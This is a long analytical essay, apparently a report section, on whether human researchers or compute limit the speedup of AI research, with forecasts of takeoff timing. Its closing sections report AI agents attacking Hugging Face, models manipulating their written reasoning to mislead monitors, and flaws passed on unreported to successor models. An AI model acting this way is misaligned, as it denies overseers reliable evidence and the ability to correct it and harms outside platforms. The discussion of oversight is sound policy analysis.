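Models improve through better software and larger training runs. If the runs keep growing at their old rate, software has to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall rate of progress, and Cotra assumes 2x to 3x. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, the labor speedup has to be the square of the software speedup, or 4x to 9x. Holding the new pace then takes more and more labor, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Cotra's rough guess is that the labor speedup needed today is 10x, as if each researcher lived through ten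 days for every calendar day. Anthropic staff have informally reported a similar figure of 12x.

If Cotra is right, compute and the growing difficulty of finding improvements explain most of the gap between task speedups and progress, much more than the shortage of human hours does. Under fixed proportions, a 10x gain would require agents to do 90% of the work without supervision, while in August Claude led 26% of the work.

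A tenfold increase in output per researcher is hard to reconcile with the code figures, though. Even if code output had doubled again by October, to 16 times the old level, AI would also have to speed up the other half of the work about sixfold to reach 10x at an elasticity of 1. Agents probably don't speed it up that much, since their research judgment still draws complaints. The self-reports add little support because the earlier ones already looked too high.

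A simpler calculation gives a much lower number. If the index measures research progress directly, and labor and compute combine as in Greenblatt's earlier formula, the 1.7x that METR's guess assigns to AI would require output per researcher to increase by a factor of about 2.6, almost the same as Kwa's 2.5x. This leaves out Cotra's correction for training runs, so it is better read as a low estimate than as confirmation of Kwa's. The true figure is probably between 2.5x and 5x, and nobody outside Anthropic has the data to narrow that range much.

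### Trading colleagues for agents

In OpenAI's November survey, the median respondent would trade 40% of their team for three months of frontier agents. People who work with both evidently think agents can stand in for some people.

The implied gain of 1.67x per person doesn't show how easily agents can substitute for researchers, because very different elasticities of substitution can produce the same gain. Under fixed proportions with full redeployment, agents would have to do 40% of the researchers' old work to produce it. At an elasticity of 0.5, they would have to do only 23%.

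The two cases lead to different decisions about a second trade. If a team of 100 had made the first trade, OpenAI could then offer the remaining 60 people twice as many agents in exchange for more of their colleagues. Under fixed proportions, they should refuse to give up anyone, because they already have all the agent labor they can use, and losing 30 more people would halve their output. With an elasticity of 1 and 40% of the tasks automated, the extra agents would be worth 37% of the remaining team. The survey asked about the first trade, but the human limit concerns later ones.

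A team can also spare people more easily than a company can, because it can take its hard questions to other teams. It couldn't do that if every team had given up 40% of its staff. People who imagine a smaller team may assume that it keeps all its chips. Each remaining researcher would then have two thirds more experiment compute, and if the team had been short of chips, losing the others might barely slow it down. A team's willingness to give up people could therefore mean that agents replace people well, or that people weren't the scarce input.

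### Which elasticities fit

An elasticity of substitution between about 0.5 and 1 fits these figures best. Fixed proportions would require three quarters of Anthropic's code to be surplus, which is possible but seems too high. An elasticity well above 1 also fits badly, because researchers would then want to spend most of their time producing code and would have little reason to complain about a shortage of reviewers.

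The range of elasticities from 0.5 to 1 includes both a low ceiling and no ceiling. The gap between task speedups and research speedups can't show which is right, because a gap appears even at an elasticity of 1, where 8 times the code yields 2.8 times the output. More automation would show which is right. If code of the same quality rose from 8 to 64 times the old level, output per researcher would rise from 2.8 to 8 times the old level at an elasticity of 1, but only to 3.8 times at 0.5. If a lab's code output multiplied again while progress barely sped up, that would be good evidence of a human limit, provided that chips weren't the constraint.

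### Other causes of the acceleration

Larger training runs would raise benchmark scores even if research went no faster, and labs have more money to spend on them. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2x in 2024 and 4.7x in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8x in early 2026. METR saw Anthropic's figures on training compute and still gave AI most of the credit, which is some evidence for AI's role, but its reasons are redacted.

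Hiring is a weaker explanation, because it would have made progress accelerate only if staff growth had sped up. Anthropic's staff has grown enormously, but it was growing just as fast during METR's comparison period.

The timing also makes it less likely that agents caused the whole acceleration. METR dates the faster pace from October 2025, but Claude still led less than 1% of Anthropic's research and development work in February 2026. Agents were already helping people write code, and code output in late 2025 was 2.5 times the old level. Under Kwa's model combined with Greenblatt's formula, that increase would make research about 1.3 times as fast, and the 8x output of the following spring would make it about 1.8 times as fast. Both are below 1.9x, so either AI was helping with much more than code or something else was also speeding up the improvement of Anthropic's models.

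## Whether people or computing power are the scarcer input

Most of the calculations so far assume that chips are plentiful.

### Ten percent more of each

One way to tell which input is scarcer is to compare how much research output would rise with 10% more researchers and with 10% more experiment compute. In Greenblatt's earlier formula, which gives labor slightly more weight than compute, the increases are 5.4% and 4.4% respectively, so neither input is much scarcer than the other.

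Another way to judge scarcity is to compare what a lab would pay for more of an input with what it costs. Suppose a lab spends $200 million a year on researchers and $800 million on research compute, and 10% more of either would raise output by 5%. If the lab already buys as much compute as it finds worthwhile, the 5% gain must be worth about $80 million, the cost of 10% more compute. The lab would then pay up to $80 million for 10% more researchers, who cost only $20 million at current salaries. Researchers are therefore the scarcer input relative to their price, even though a 10% increase in either input adds the same amount of research.

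*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a lab could buy every input at a fixed price, 1% more of an input would raise output by 1% times that input's share of spending. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. Under this rule, 10% more researchers would raise output by about 3%. The true figure is probably higher, because labs can't hire all the researchers they want.

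Compute matters much less in most other research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses US data to put labor at around 70% of research and development spending. If the elasticity of substitution between labor and equipment is 1, ten times as much labor would make research 5 times as fast when labor's share is 70%, but only 2.2 times as fast when it is one third.

### How the answer can switch

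Suppose a lab's researchers work a total of 1,000 hours a week, each experiment takes ten of those hours, and the lab has enough chips for 150 experiments a week. The lab runs 100 experiments a week and leaves a third of its chips idle. It could run ten more experiments a week if it had 10% more researchers, but adding 10% more chips would not increase the number.

Agents then take over the coding, which cuts the human time per experiment to five hours. The researchers could now handle 200 experiments, but the lab has enough chips for only 150. Adding 10% more chips would therefore allow 15 more experiments, while adding 10% more researchers would allow none. If the lab doubled its chips, researchers would become the limit again, at 200 experiments.

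If the agents used a fifth of the original supply of chips, the lab would have room for only 120 experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 announcement that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share was probably tiny at first, but it can't grow 100-fold again unless it is still below 1%.

In this example only one input limits progress at a time, because each experiment needs a fixed number of human hours. In practice, people can spend more or less time choosing an experiment, and better choices make the same chips more productive, so both inputs can limit progress at once. Suppose a lab has chips for 100 experiments and 1,000 human hours to choose and design them. At ten hours each, 20 experiments find an improvement, and the success rate is proportional to the square root of the hours spent per experiment.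 With 10% more hours, the lab finds about 21 improvements. With 10% more chips it also finds about 21, because it runs more experiments but chooses each one a little less carefully.

*TasteVal* (2026) offers some evidence that careful thought can save compute. It compares how well AI systems and human experts choose experiments, and expresses the quality of their choices as a compute multiplier, which is roughly how much extra compute those choices are worth. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier rose as the model thought more. In one setting, the model couldn't go idle between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. A lab short of chips for experiments might therefore gain from having its agents think more, although the thinking uses chips too.

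### The case for compute

Agents could multiply research labor much faster than a lab can add chips. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, modeled this with a constant-elasticity formula like the earlier one for tasks, using labor and research compute as the inputs. The table shows results from such a formula when the two inputs are equally important at first and the lab's compute stays fixed.

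| Elasticity between labor and compute | Twice the labor | 100 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1x | 1x | 1x |
| 0.5 | 1.33x | 2x | 2x |
| 0.8 | 1.39x | 5.3x | 16x |
| 1 | 1.41x | 10x | no limit |
| 2.58 | 1.47x | 35x | no limit |

Any elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on research, but the ceiling may be very high. At an elasticity of 0.9 it is 512x, and other limits would probably matter long before a lab reached it.

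The best-known attempt to measure this elasticity at frontier labs, Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, produced two contradictory estimates. It used a total of 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period, and the labs responded by using far more of it per employee. This gives one estimate of 2.58, which implies that compute and researchers are easy to substitute for each other.

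The other answer comes from counting experiments near the scale of the lab's largest models instead of raw compute. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to hiring a researcher, even though chips got cheaper. With this measure, the estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is about zero, meaning that research needs the two in roughly fixed proportions.

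The disagreement is mostly about what counts as a useful experiment. If a test on a small model shows what would happen in a large one, a lab can use cheap chips to run many more useful tests. But if only near-frontier tests are informative, a lab with ten times as many chips can still run no more of them if each test now needs ten times as much computing power.

The data can't settle which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every lab in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, which they warn could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs used 10%. That makes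 research compute nine times training compute instead of a third of it, though the two sources may define research differently. A wrong ratio would affect the estimates only if the true ratio changed over time.

The higher estimate also depends heavily on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the line between substitutes and complements. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on a compute bottleneck as mixed, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that the extent of the bottleneck isn't publicly established.

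A lab could learn more by randomly assigning teams different amounts of labor and compute and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this but note its expense. A cheaper version would vary the amount of agent labor instead of human labor. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both.

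The managers' answers would show which input is scarcer today. They would reveal little about the elasticity, because doubling labor multiplies progress by 1.33 to 1.47 at every elasticity in the table from 0.5 up, and few managers could judge progress that precisely. The differences become obvious at 100 times the labor, which no manager has experienced.

### Thirty copies of every colleague

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews about an even larger change. In March 2024, five current or former researchers at leading AI companies imagined 30 AI copies replacing each person at their company. Each copy could do everything that person could do at a computer, 30 times as fast, giving the company 900 times the labor. In this scenario, compute for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate, and the company had extra chips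 to run the copies.

| Researcher | How long the progress would take | Speedup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | three years' progress in two years, 30 years' in ten | 1.5x to 3x |
| 2 | five years' progress in 18 months | 3.3x |
| 3 | 60 years' progress in three years | 20x |
| 4 | three years' progress in under four months, ten years' in three or four | 2.5x to 10x |
| 5 | three years' progress in one year, ten years' in one or two | 3x to 10x |

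Most of the five researchers named the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute. If labor and compute start out equally important, a 2x speedup from 900 times the labor implies an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and a 20x speedup implies about 0.93. Both values are below 1, so all five researchers seem to think of the two inputs as complements, but they disagree widely about the maximum speedup from adding labor alone.

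Much of the disagreement is about how much more researchers could achieve with the same chips by working better. Researcher 5 thought that running experiments at smaller scales wherever possible would give only a 15 to 20% speedup, while Researcher 3 expected a 10x gain. For dividing people and chips better between projects, Researcher 5 estimated a gain of 5% and Researcher 3 a gain of 10x to 100x. Several researchers said that small experiments are limited mostly by coding time, so abundant labor would speed them up. But some methods work only in large models. Training on human feedback, for example, helped GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2.

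Forethought interviewed only five people, too few for their average answer to carry much weight, and found them through its interviewers' professional networks. Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. They also answered before anyone had worked with agents like those of 2026.

### The case for people

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a 2025 post, Greenblatt and Lifland ask why, if taking away most of a lab's labor would cripple it, adding a great deal of labor wouldn't help almost as much. They compare three imaginary companies, measuring compute in H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

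| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | median at a frontier company | like today's frontier companies after rapid expansion | level of the world's 100 best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

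The three companies have the same total compute, but SlowCorp has to use it in a week. AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one calendar year in which AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore any advantage from running one experiment for decades, and any difficulty SlowCorp would have spreading its work over so many chips.

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves. NormalCorp has about 250 times as much researcher time as SlowCorp, and AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times as much as NormalCorp. Going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should therefore help at least about as much as going from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. That means AutomatedCorp should progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, though Greenblatt's best guess is 20 times.

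The weak point is the assumption that adding labor helps about as much as removing it hurts. Greenblatt and Lifland discuss the example of growing wheat with land and water. With a hundredth of the water, a farm would grow much less wheat, but a hundred times the water would hardly help. If labs have balanced their spending on people and chips, they may likewise lose much more from cutting labor than they would gain from adding it. At an elasticity of 0.5, with both inputs equally important at NormalCorp, cutting labor 250-fold would reduce output about 125-fold, while raising it 2,500-fold would only double output. So even if SlowCorp would certainly do terribly, AutomatedCorp might do little better than NormalCorp.

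Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this matters much. The compute used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, so if research worked well only within a narrow range of people-to-chip ratios, it should have faltered long ago. They also point out that labs can't simply pay for much faster or much better employees, so there is little reason to think today's labs have exactly as much labor as they can use.

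One commenter replied that the real compute objection concerns the number of experiments on near-frontier models, which didn't grow ten-million-fold because the frontier models grew too. The commenter doubted that researchers could have invented reasoning models or training on human feedback by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, because models that small might have been too weak to show any effect.

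Greenblatt answered that AutomatedCorp could aim for smaller frontier models. It might make its training runs about 1,000 times smaller, giving up the equivalent of a little over four years of algorithmic progress, in exchange for many more experiments near its chosen scale. The commenter found this plausible. The approach works only if the faster progress makes up for the lost scale and if the abilities the lab wants can appear in smaller models.

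Another commenter objected to the comparison with SlowCorp because, with 625,000 chips per researcher, it would be trying to use methods developed for a very different ratio. A company that had always had that many chips per researcher would have automated much more of its testing. If SlowCorp had done the same, it would do less badly than readers imagine, and the implied gain for AutomatedCorp would be smaller.

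### When agents do only part of the research

The interviews and AutomatedCorp both assume that AI does every research task, so neither includes a shortage of human hours. They are evidence about how much a limited supply of chips would slow a fully automated lab. The comparison between SlowCorp and NormalCorp is more relevant to partly automated research because people do the work in both, but a 250-fold difference in labor is weak evidence about the value of adding 10% more.

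The earlier ceilings on research output have the opposite gap. Tadepalli's model, for example, counts the chips that run agents but leaves out the compute used for experiments. If human hours allow research labor to grow tenfold while experiment compute stays fixed, research would be only 3.5 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula.

If labor and compute are complements, the case that compute is the scarcer input gets stronger as automation spreads. The table shows the gain from 10% more of each. It assumes that their elasticity of substitution is 0.5, that they are equally important at first, and that research tasks need fixed proportions of labor. It also assumes that agents are plentiful, freed staff move to the remaining tasks, and the lab adds no chips in the meantime.

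| Share of tasks automated | 10% more people | 10% more experiment compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Half | 3.1% | 6.5% |
| 90% | 0.8% | 9.0% |

In the last row, people still limit research labor, but extra research labor now adds little. Labs are adding chips quickly, which makes people scarcer relative to computing power. But if only near-frontier experiments count, the added chips help only to the extent that the number of chips grows faster than the size of the largest training runs.

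The strongest argument that people are the scarcer input concerns how labs could get around a shortage of compute. The largest savings the interviewed researchers imagined came from choosing better projects and knowing when a small test is enough. Both take judgment, and agents are still weaker at judgment than at coding. Partial automation therefore gives a lab plenty of labor that uses compute before it gives much labor that saves it. Until agents choose experiments well, a shortage of compute makes good researchers more valuable, because they waste less of it.

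At today's frontier labs, 10% more researchers or 10% more computing power would probably raise output by several percent, though the gain would vary widely between teams. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) suggests looking for the part of the workflow that produces work faster than the next part can absorb it, and predicts that this will differ between programs in the same laboratory. A team preparing a core training run may have dozens of promising changes waiting for chips, while a team running small experiments may have hundreds of results that nobody has had time to read.

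## How long the human limit would last

The human limit ends when extra human hours barely raise research output, for example, when 10% more hours would add less than 1% to output. By then, agents may have learned the last essential tasks, or another input may have become scarcer than people. In the earlier example where labor and compute are complements, compute had become the limit by the time agents did 90% of the work.

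If chips and agents stay plentiful, human hours remain the limiting input even as people's share of the work shrinks. If tasks must be done in fixed proportions, 10% more human hours raise output by 10% whether people do half the tasks or 1% of them. But when people do only 1%, the lab can work up to 100 times as fast as it did before automation, so the human limit would be hard to see from outside.

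### When people's share keeps halving

Suppose people do half of a lab's research today, counting supervision, and always move to whatever work is left. The ceiling on output is then 1 divided by their share, by the formula for full redeployment, so it doubles every d months if the share halves every d months.

| Time from now | d = 6 | d = 24 | d = 6, but the share stops falling at 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
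| Now | 50% left, 2x | 50% left, 2x | 50% left, 2x |
| 1 year | 12.5% left, 8x | 35% left, 2.8x | 12.5% left, 8x |
| 2 years | 3.1% left, 32x | 25% left, 4x | 5% left, 20x |
| 4 years | 0.2% left, 512x | 12.5% left, 8x | 5% left, 20x |

In the last column, the share stops falling when it reaches 5%, after about 20 months, so the ceiling stays at 20x from then on. This makes little difference over the first two years. A lab working at its ceiling would do about 22 years of research at the old human pace if the share kept halving, and about 20 if it stopped at 5%. Over four years, it would do about 370 years of research in the first case and about 60 in the second.

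Even if agents could learn every task, the share of work done by people can stop falling if new work for people keeps appearing. For example, if agents take over half of people's remaining work every six months, and new human work equal to 2.5% of the total appears over the same period, the human share settles at 5%.

The table also holds d constant, although faster research should speed up automation. Suppose the first halving takes six months and each later one needs the same amount of research. The pace of research doubles with each halving, so the second takes three months, the third takes six weeks, and all of them together take a year. If each halving needs twice as much research as the one before, d stays at six months. If each needs four times as much, the halvings take six months, then 12, then 24. How long the limit lasts therefore depends mostly on how quickly the remaining tasks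 get harder to automate.

### Longer tasks every few months

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the horizon on mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. If the trend continued, public models would complete half of all month-long tasks of this kind by about September 2027.

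The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an earlier version of the measurement, METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, an error that large would shift an extrapolated date by only about four months. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and could change the doubling time.

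Growth in time horizons may slow down. *METR time horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that they were growing tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold a year before 2024. It attributed the faster growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its score. Labs could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets. Once it takes up a large part, that spending can grow only about as fast as total compute, so the post predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure does not show one yet.

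Forecasters have mostly had to raise their predictions. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster describes predicting a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026. A month later, a new model reached about 12 hours, which made the prediction look far too low. It turned out fairly close to the 27 hours measured in November, although that measurement used different tasks.

Reading d off this trend would be a mistake, because each doubling in the length of the tasks that agents can do has so far removed much less than half of the remaining human work. The horizon doubled between four and five times from March 2025 to November 2026. If each doubling had halved the share of research left to people, only about 4% would remain. But Claude led just 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August.

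### What OpenAI plans for March 2028

OpenAI has kept its March 2028 date for an automated AI researcher but has changed how it describes the goal. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reports that the goal was at first a fully autonomous system that could run independent research projects. By September 2026, OpenAI described a researcher that works under human supervision, and reported strong progress toward the same date. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* states that the company believes internally that AI systems may do a "significant fraction" of its research by March 2028, alongside its own researchers.

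These versions have very different consequences for the human limit. A fully autonomous researcher that was good at every task would end it. If "a significant fraction" means half, the speedup under fixed proportions would be at most 2x and people would still be the binding input, so OpenAI could meet its goal on time without removing the human limit.

### Forecasts of a takeoff

*AI 2027* placed its takeoff in 2027, but its forecasters have since moved their dates by years in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than the project's earlier model had, largely because the forecasters now expected less help from AI before that point. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they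 later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected growth in human labor and training compute to slow, which would delay the takeoff further unless help from AI compensated.

Forecast dates then moved earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that Kokotajlo's median for the arrival of an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define its arrival as the point when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo moved his date partly because, after seeing Claude Opus 4.6, he judged that an automated coder would have to complete one-year tasks, rather than three-year tasks, 80% of the time. If AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, doubles every four months, that alone brings the date forward by about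 six months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon would be enough to identify an automated coder.

METR's assessment of Anthropic prompted the largest recent change in forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher during 2027, unless labs deliberately slow down substantially. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The table shows the dates their methods give for the superhuman researcher.

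| Method | Predicted date |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste (skill at choosing what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | late 2027 |
| Extend the research speedup per point on Epoch AI's capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

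The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several methods use the same few measurements from Anthropic. The earliest date also comes from a model that had just failed a test, in which its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance to a research speedup of 1.7x by November 2026, the figure that METR's estimates imply. Keeping only the runs that reached 1.7x means relying on a small and unusual subset of the model's runs. Lifland and colleagues investigated why the model had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

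At the low end of METR's range, AI's part of the speedup would be only about 1.24x, which would be much less surprising.

The arrival of a superhuman AI researcher wouldn't quite end the human limit. By the forecasters' definition, it arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. No essential task can then depend on people, because if one did, AI researchers alone would produce nothing. But the company might still do better with both, so extra human hours could remain useful for a while.

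*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) considers what would happen after AI had fully automated research at a lab, with the same 30 fast copies of each researcher as in Forethought's interviews. Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would then happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten would. Their central guess is that software progress would immediately become eight times as fast. They think it would probably keep accelerating, but this depends on whether better AI added research labor faster than further improvements got harder to find, much as d depends on how quickly the remaining tasks get harder.

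Those odds describe what happens after the human limit ends, but not when it ends. Davidson and Houlden assume that nobody pauses to understand developments, check safety or assess legal risk. They also assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labor and compute, which rules out a strict compute limit. Even so, their model gives only about a 20% chance of a faster takeoff than *AI 2027* forecast.

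### Benchmark tasks and ordinary research

METR's long tasks have answers that can be checked, but much research work does not. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's trend with agents' performance on real work at OpenAI and Google. It uses the 80% horizon, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google.

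If real work always lagged by a factor of 33, the delay would be about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's pace. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would matter much more.

Whether the agents' time horizon is growing seems to depend on how reliable they have to be. OpenAI's success rates for tasks of two to four hours and four to eight hours, given earlier, allow a rough estimate. A standard S-shaped curve fitted to them puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, not far from METR's trend. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to about 16.

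A curve drawn through two points is very rough. Some of the failures also may not be the agents' fault, because researchers sometimes ask for things that can't be done, an objection that Naam lists. Such requests lower the 80% figure however good the agents are. Still, high reliability matters more than the 50% horizon for ending the human limit, because a person has to check the work of an agent that fails half the time, unless a program can do the checking and the lab can run the agent again.

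Research judgment is harder to check and seems further behind. In one of METR's new tests, models designed evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are getting better at tasks that are hard to score. Also, a test that every model fails doesn't show how close they are to passing.

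The last tasks may be the hardest to automate partly because reinforcement learning works best when a program can quickly check whether an attempt succeeded. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where such checking is easy, and cautions that it may not extend to other work. An agent learning what to put into a core training run might have to wait three months for each result, as a person does. But unlike a person, it could study the records of every past run in an afternoon.

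Automation also creates new work. Labs now need people to monitor large numbers of agents, and this may become harder as models improve. Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects AI progress to be "increasingly bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". If agents learned to monitor each other well enough, this work could disappear too. But each new generation of agents may need a new kind of check, and people would probably have to design it and decide whether to trust it.

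Forecasters outside the AI Futures Project often give later dates. *METR time horizons* suggested a median of three years, or until about 2029, before artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do nearly all the mental work people do. Jones and Tonetti's date of about 2060 for explosive growth is a poor guide to how long the human limit would last at a frontier lab, because it depends on automating the whole economy, including physical work.

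### Why a straight line through Anthropic's index fails

Claude led about 1% of the work at Anthropic in February 2026 and 26% in August. If that share grows in a straight line, it will reach 100% in early 2028. If it follows an S-shaped curve, as many technologies do as they spread, it will reach 99% by about June 2027. The share of work done fully autonomously was still zero in August, so extending its trend gives no date.

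Mowshowitz reports that Todd also extended Anthropic's data and found near full automation plausible by the end of 2027. Lifland and colleagues got a similar date from the same data. But two or three simple assumptions about the shape of the curve give dates ranging from next summer to never, and six months of data is too little to tell which is right.

Part of the rise may also have been a one-time jump, if many tasks were just short of the threshold. The next quarter of the work may need a skill that has hardly improved. If the weights are based on current working hours, tasks count for less once Claude takes them over, so the index could stall while automation continues.

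The human limit would remain even at 100% on this measure, because people still supervise the tasks that AI leads. Anthropic also expects that its numbers would change if labs agreed to slow down together.

### Decisions that people keep by choice

If a lab chooses to keep people in charge of some decisions, that limit lasts until the lab changes its policy, even if agents improve. OpenAI, for example, could keep people in charge of priorities, training and deployment even if an agent made those decisions better.

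The safety argument for keeping humans involved is that AI agents with a hidden flaw may reproduce it in the successors they design and train, or fail to report it. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes the company's concern that rare cases of misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, could become more frequent and less understood until people lose control. Requiring a human decision between generations gives someone outside the loop a chance to stop flaws from being passed on.

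Keeping people in charge also requires tools that give them trustworthy evidence of what the agents are doing. Labs often monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down while working. Pachocki warns that this method is becoming less reliable, because advanced models can manipulate their written reasoning and sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any down. If the record is misleading, a manager who reads it before approving a training run delays the run without making it safer.

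One example of such a limit is OpenAI's two-week pause of reinforcement learning in the summer of 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them with simulated attacks and extend its monitoring. OpenAI says that other research continued, and that some of the affected work resumed under stricter controls while some stayed paused.

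Extra research staff wouldn't have helped much with the paused training, but extra security engineers might have ended the pause sooner. A lab that makes progress conditional on safety therefore changes which people are scarce. If agents can do most of the security work, the shortage may move again, to the few people the lab trusts to judge whether that work is good enough.

Competition discourages such policies, and does so more strongly as research speeds up. Suppose a lab adds a two-week human review to a three-month development cycle, making the cycle about 15% longer than that of a rival without a review. If agents then make the rest of the work ten times as fast at both labs, the same review makes the lab's cycle about 2.5 times as long as its rival's. But the case for the review also grows stronger, because the lab can now do 20 weeks of its old work in those two weeks.

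OpenAI concedes that the incentives of commercial and national competition are hard to escape. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's argument that a pause by only one lab would just change who leads. Anthropic wants a way for several labs in different countries to slow down together and verify that the others are doing so. Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common, and supports making the labs' safety frameworks mandatory, with outside auditors and government agencies enforcing them. Rules that bind every competitor would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of slowing down, at least if the slowdown covered the labs in every leading country.

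Pachocki also sees a case for speed, since people may need much smarter models to build defenses against dangerous AI. A lab that accepted this argument might let AI make decisions it had meant to leave to people, or it might keep people in charge of them but give them less time to decide. If a two-week review shrank to two days and then to a signature on an agent's summary, the human limit would be gone even though the policy hadn't changed.
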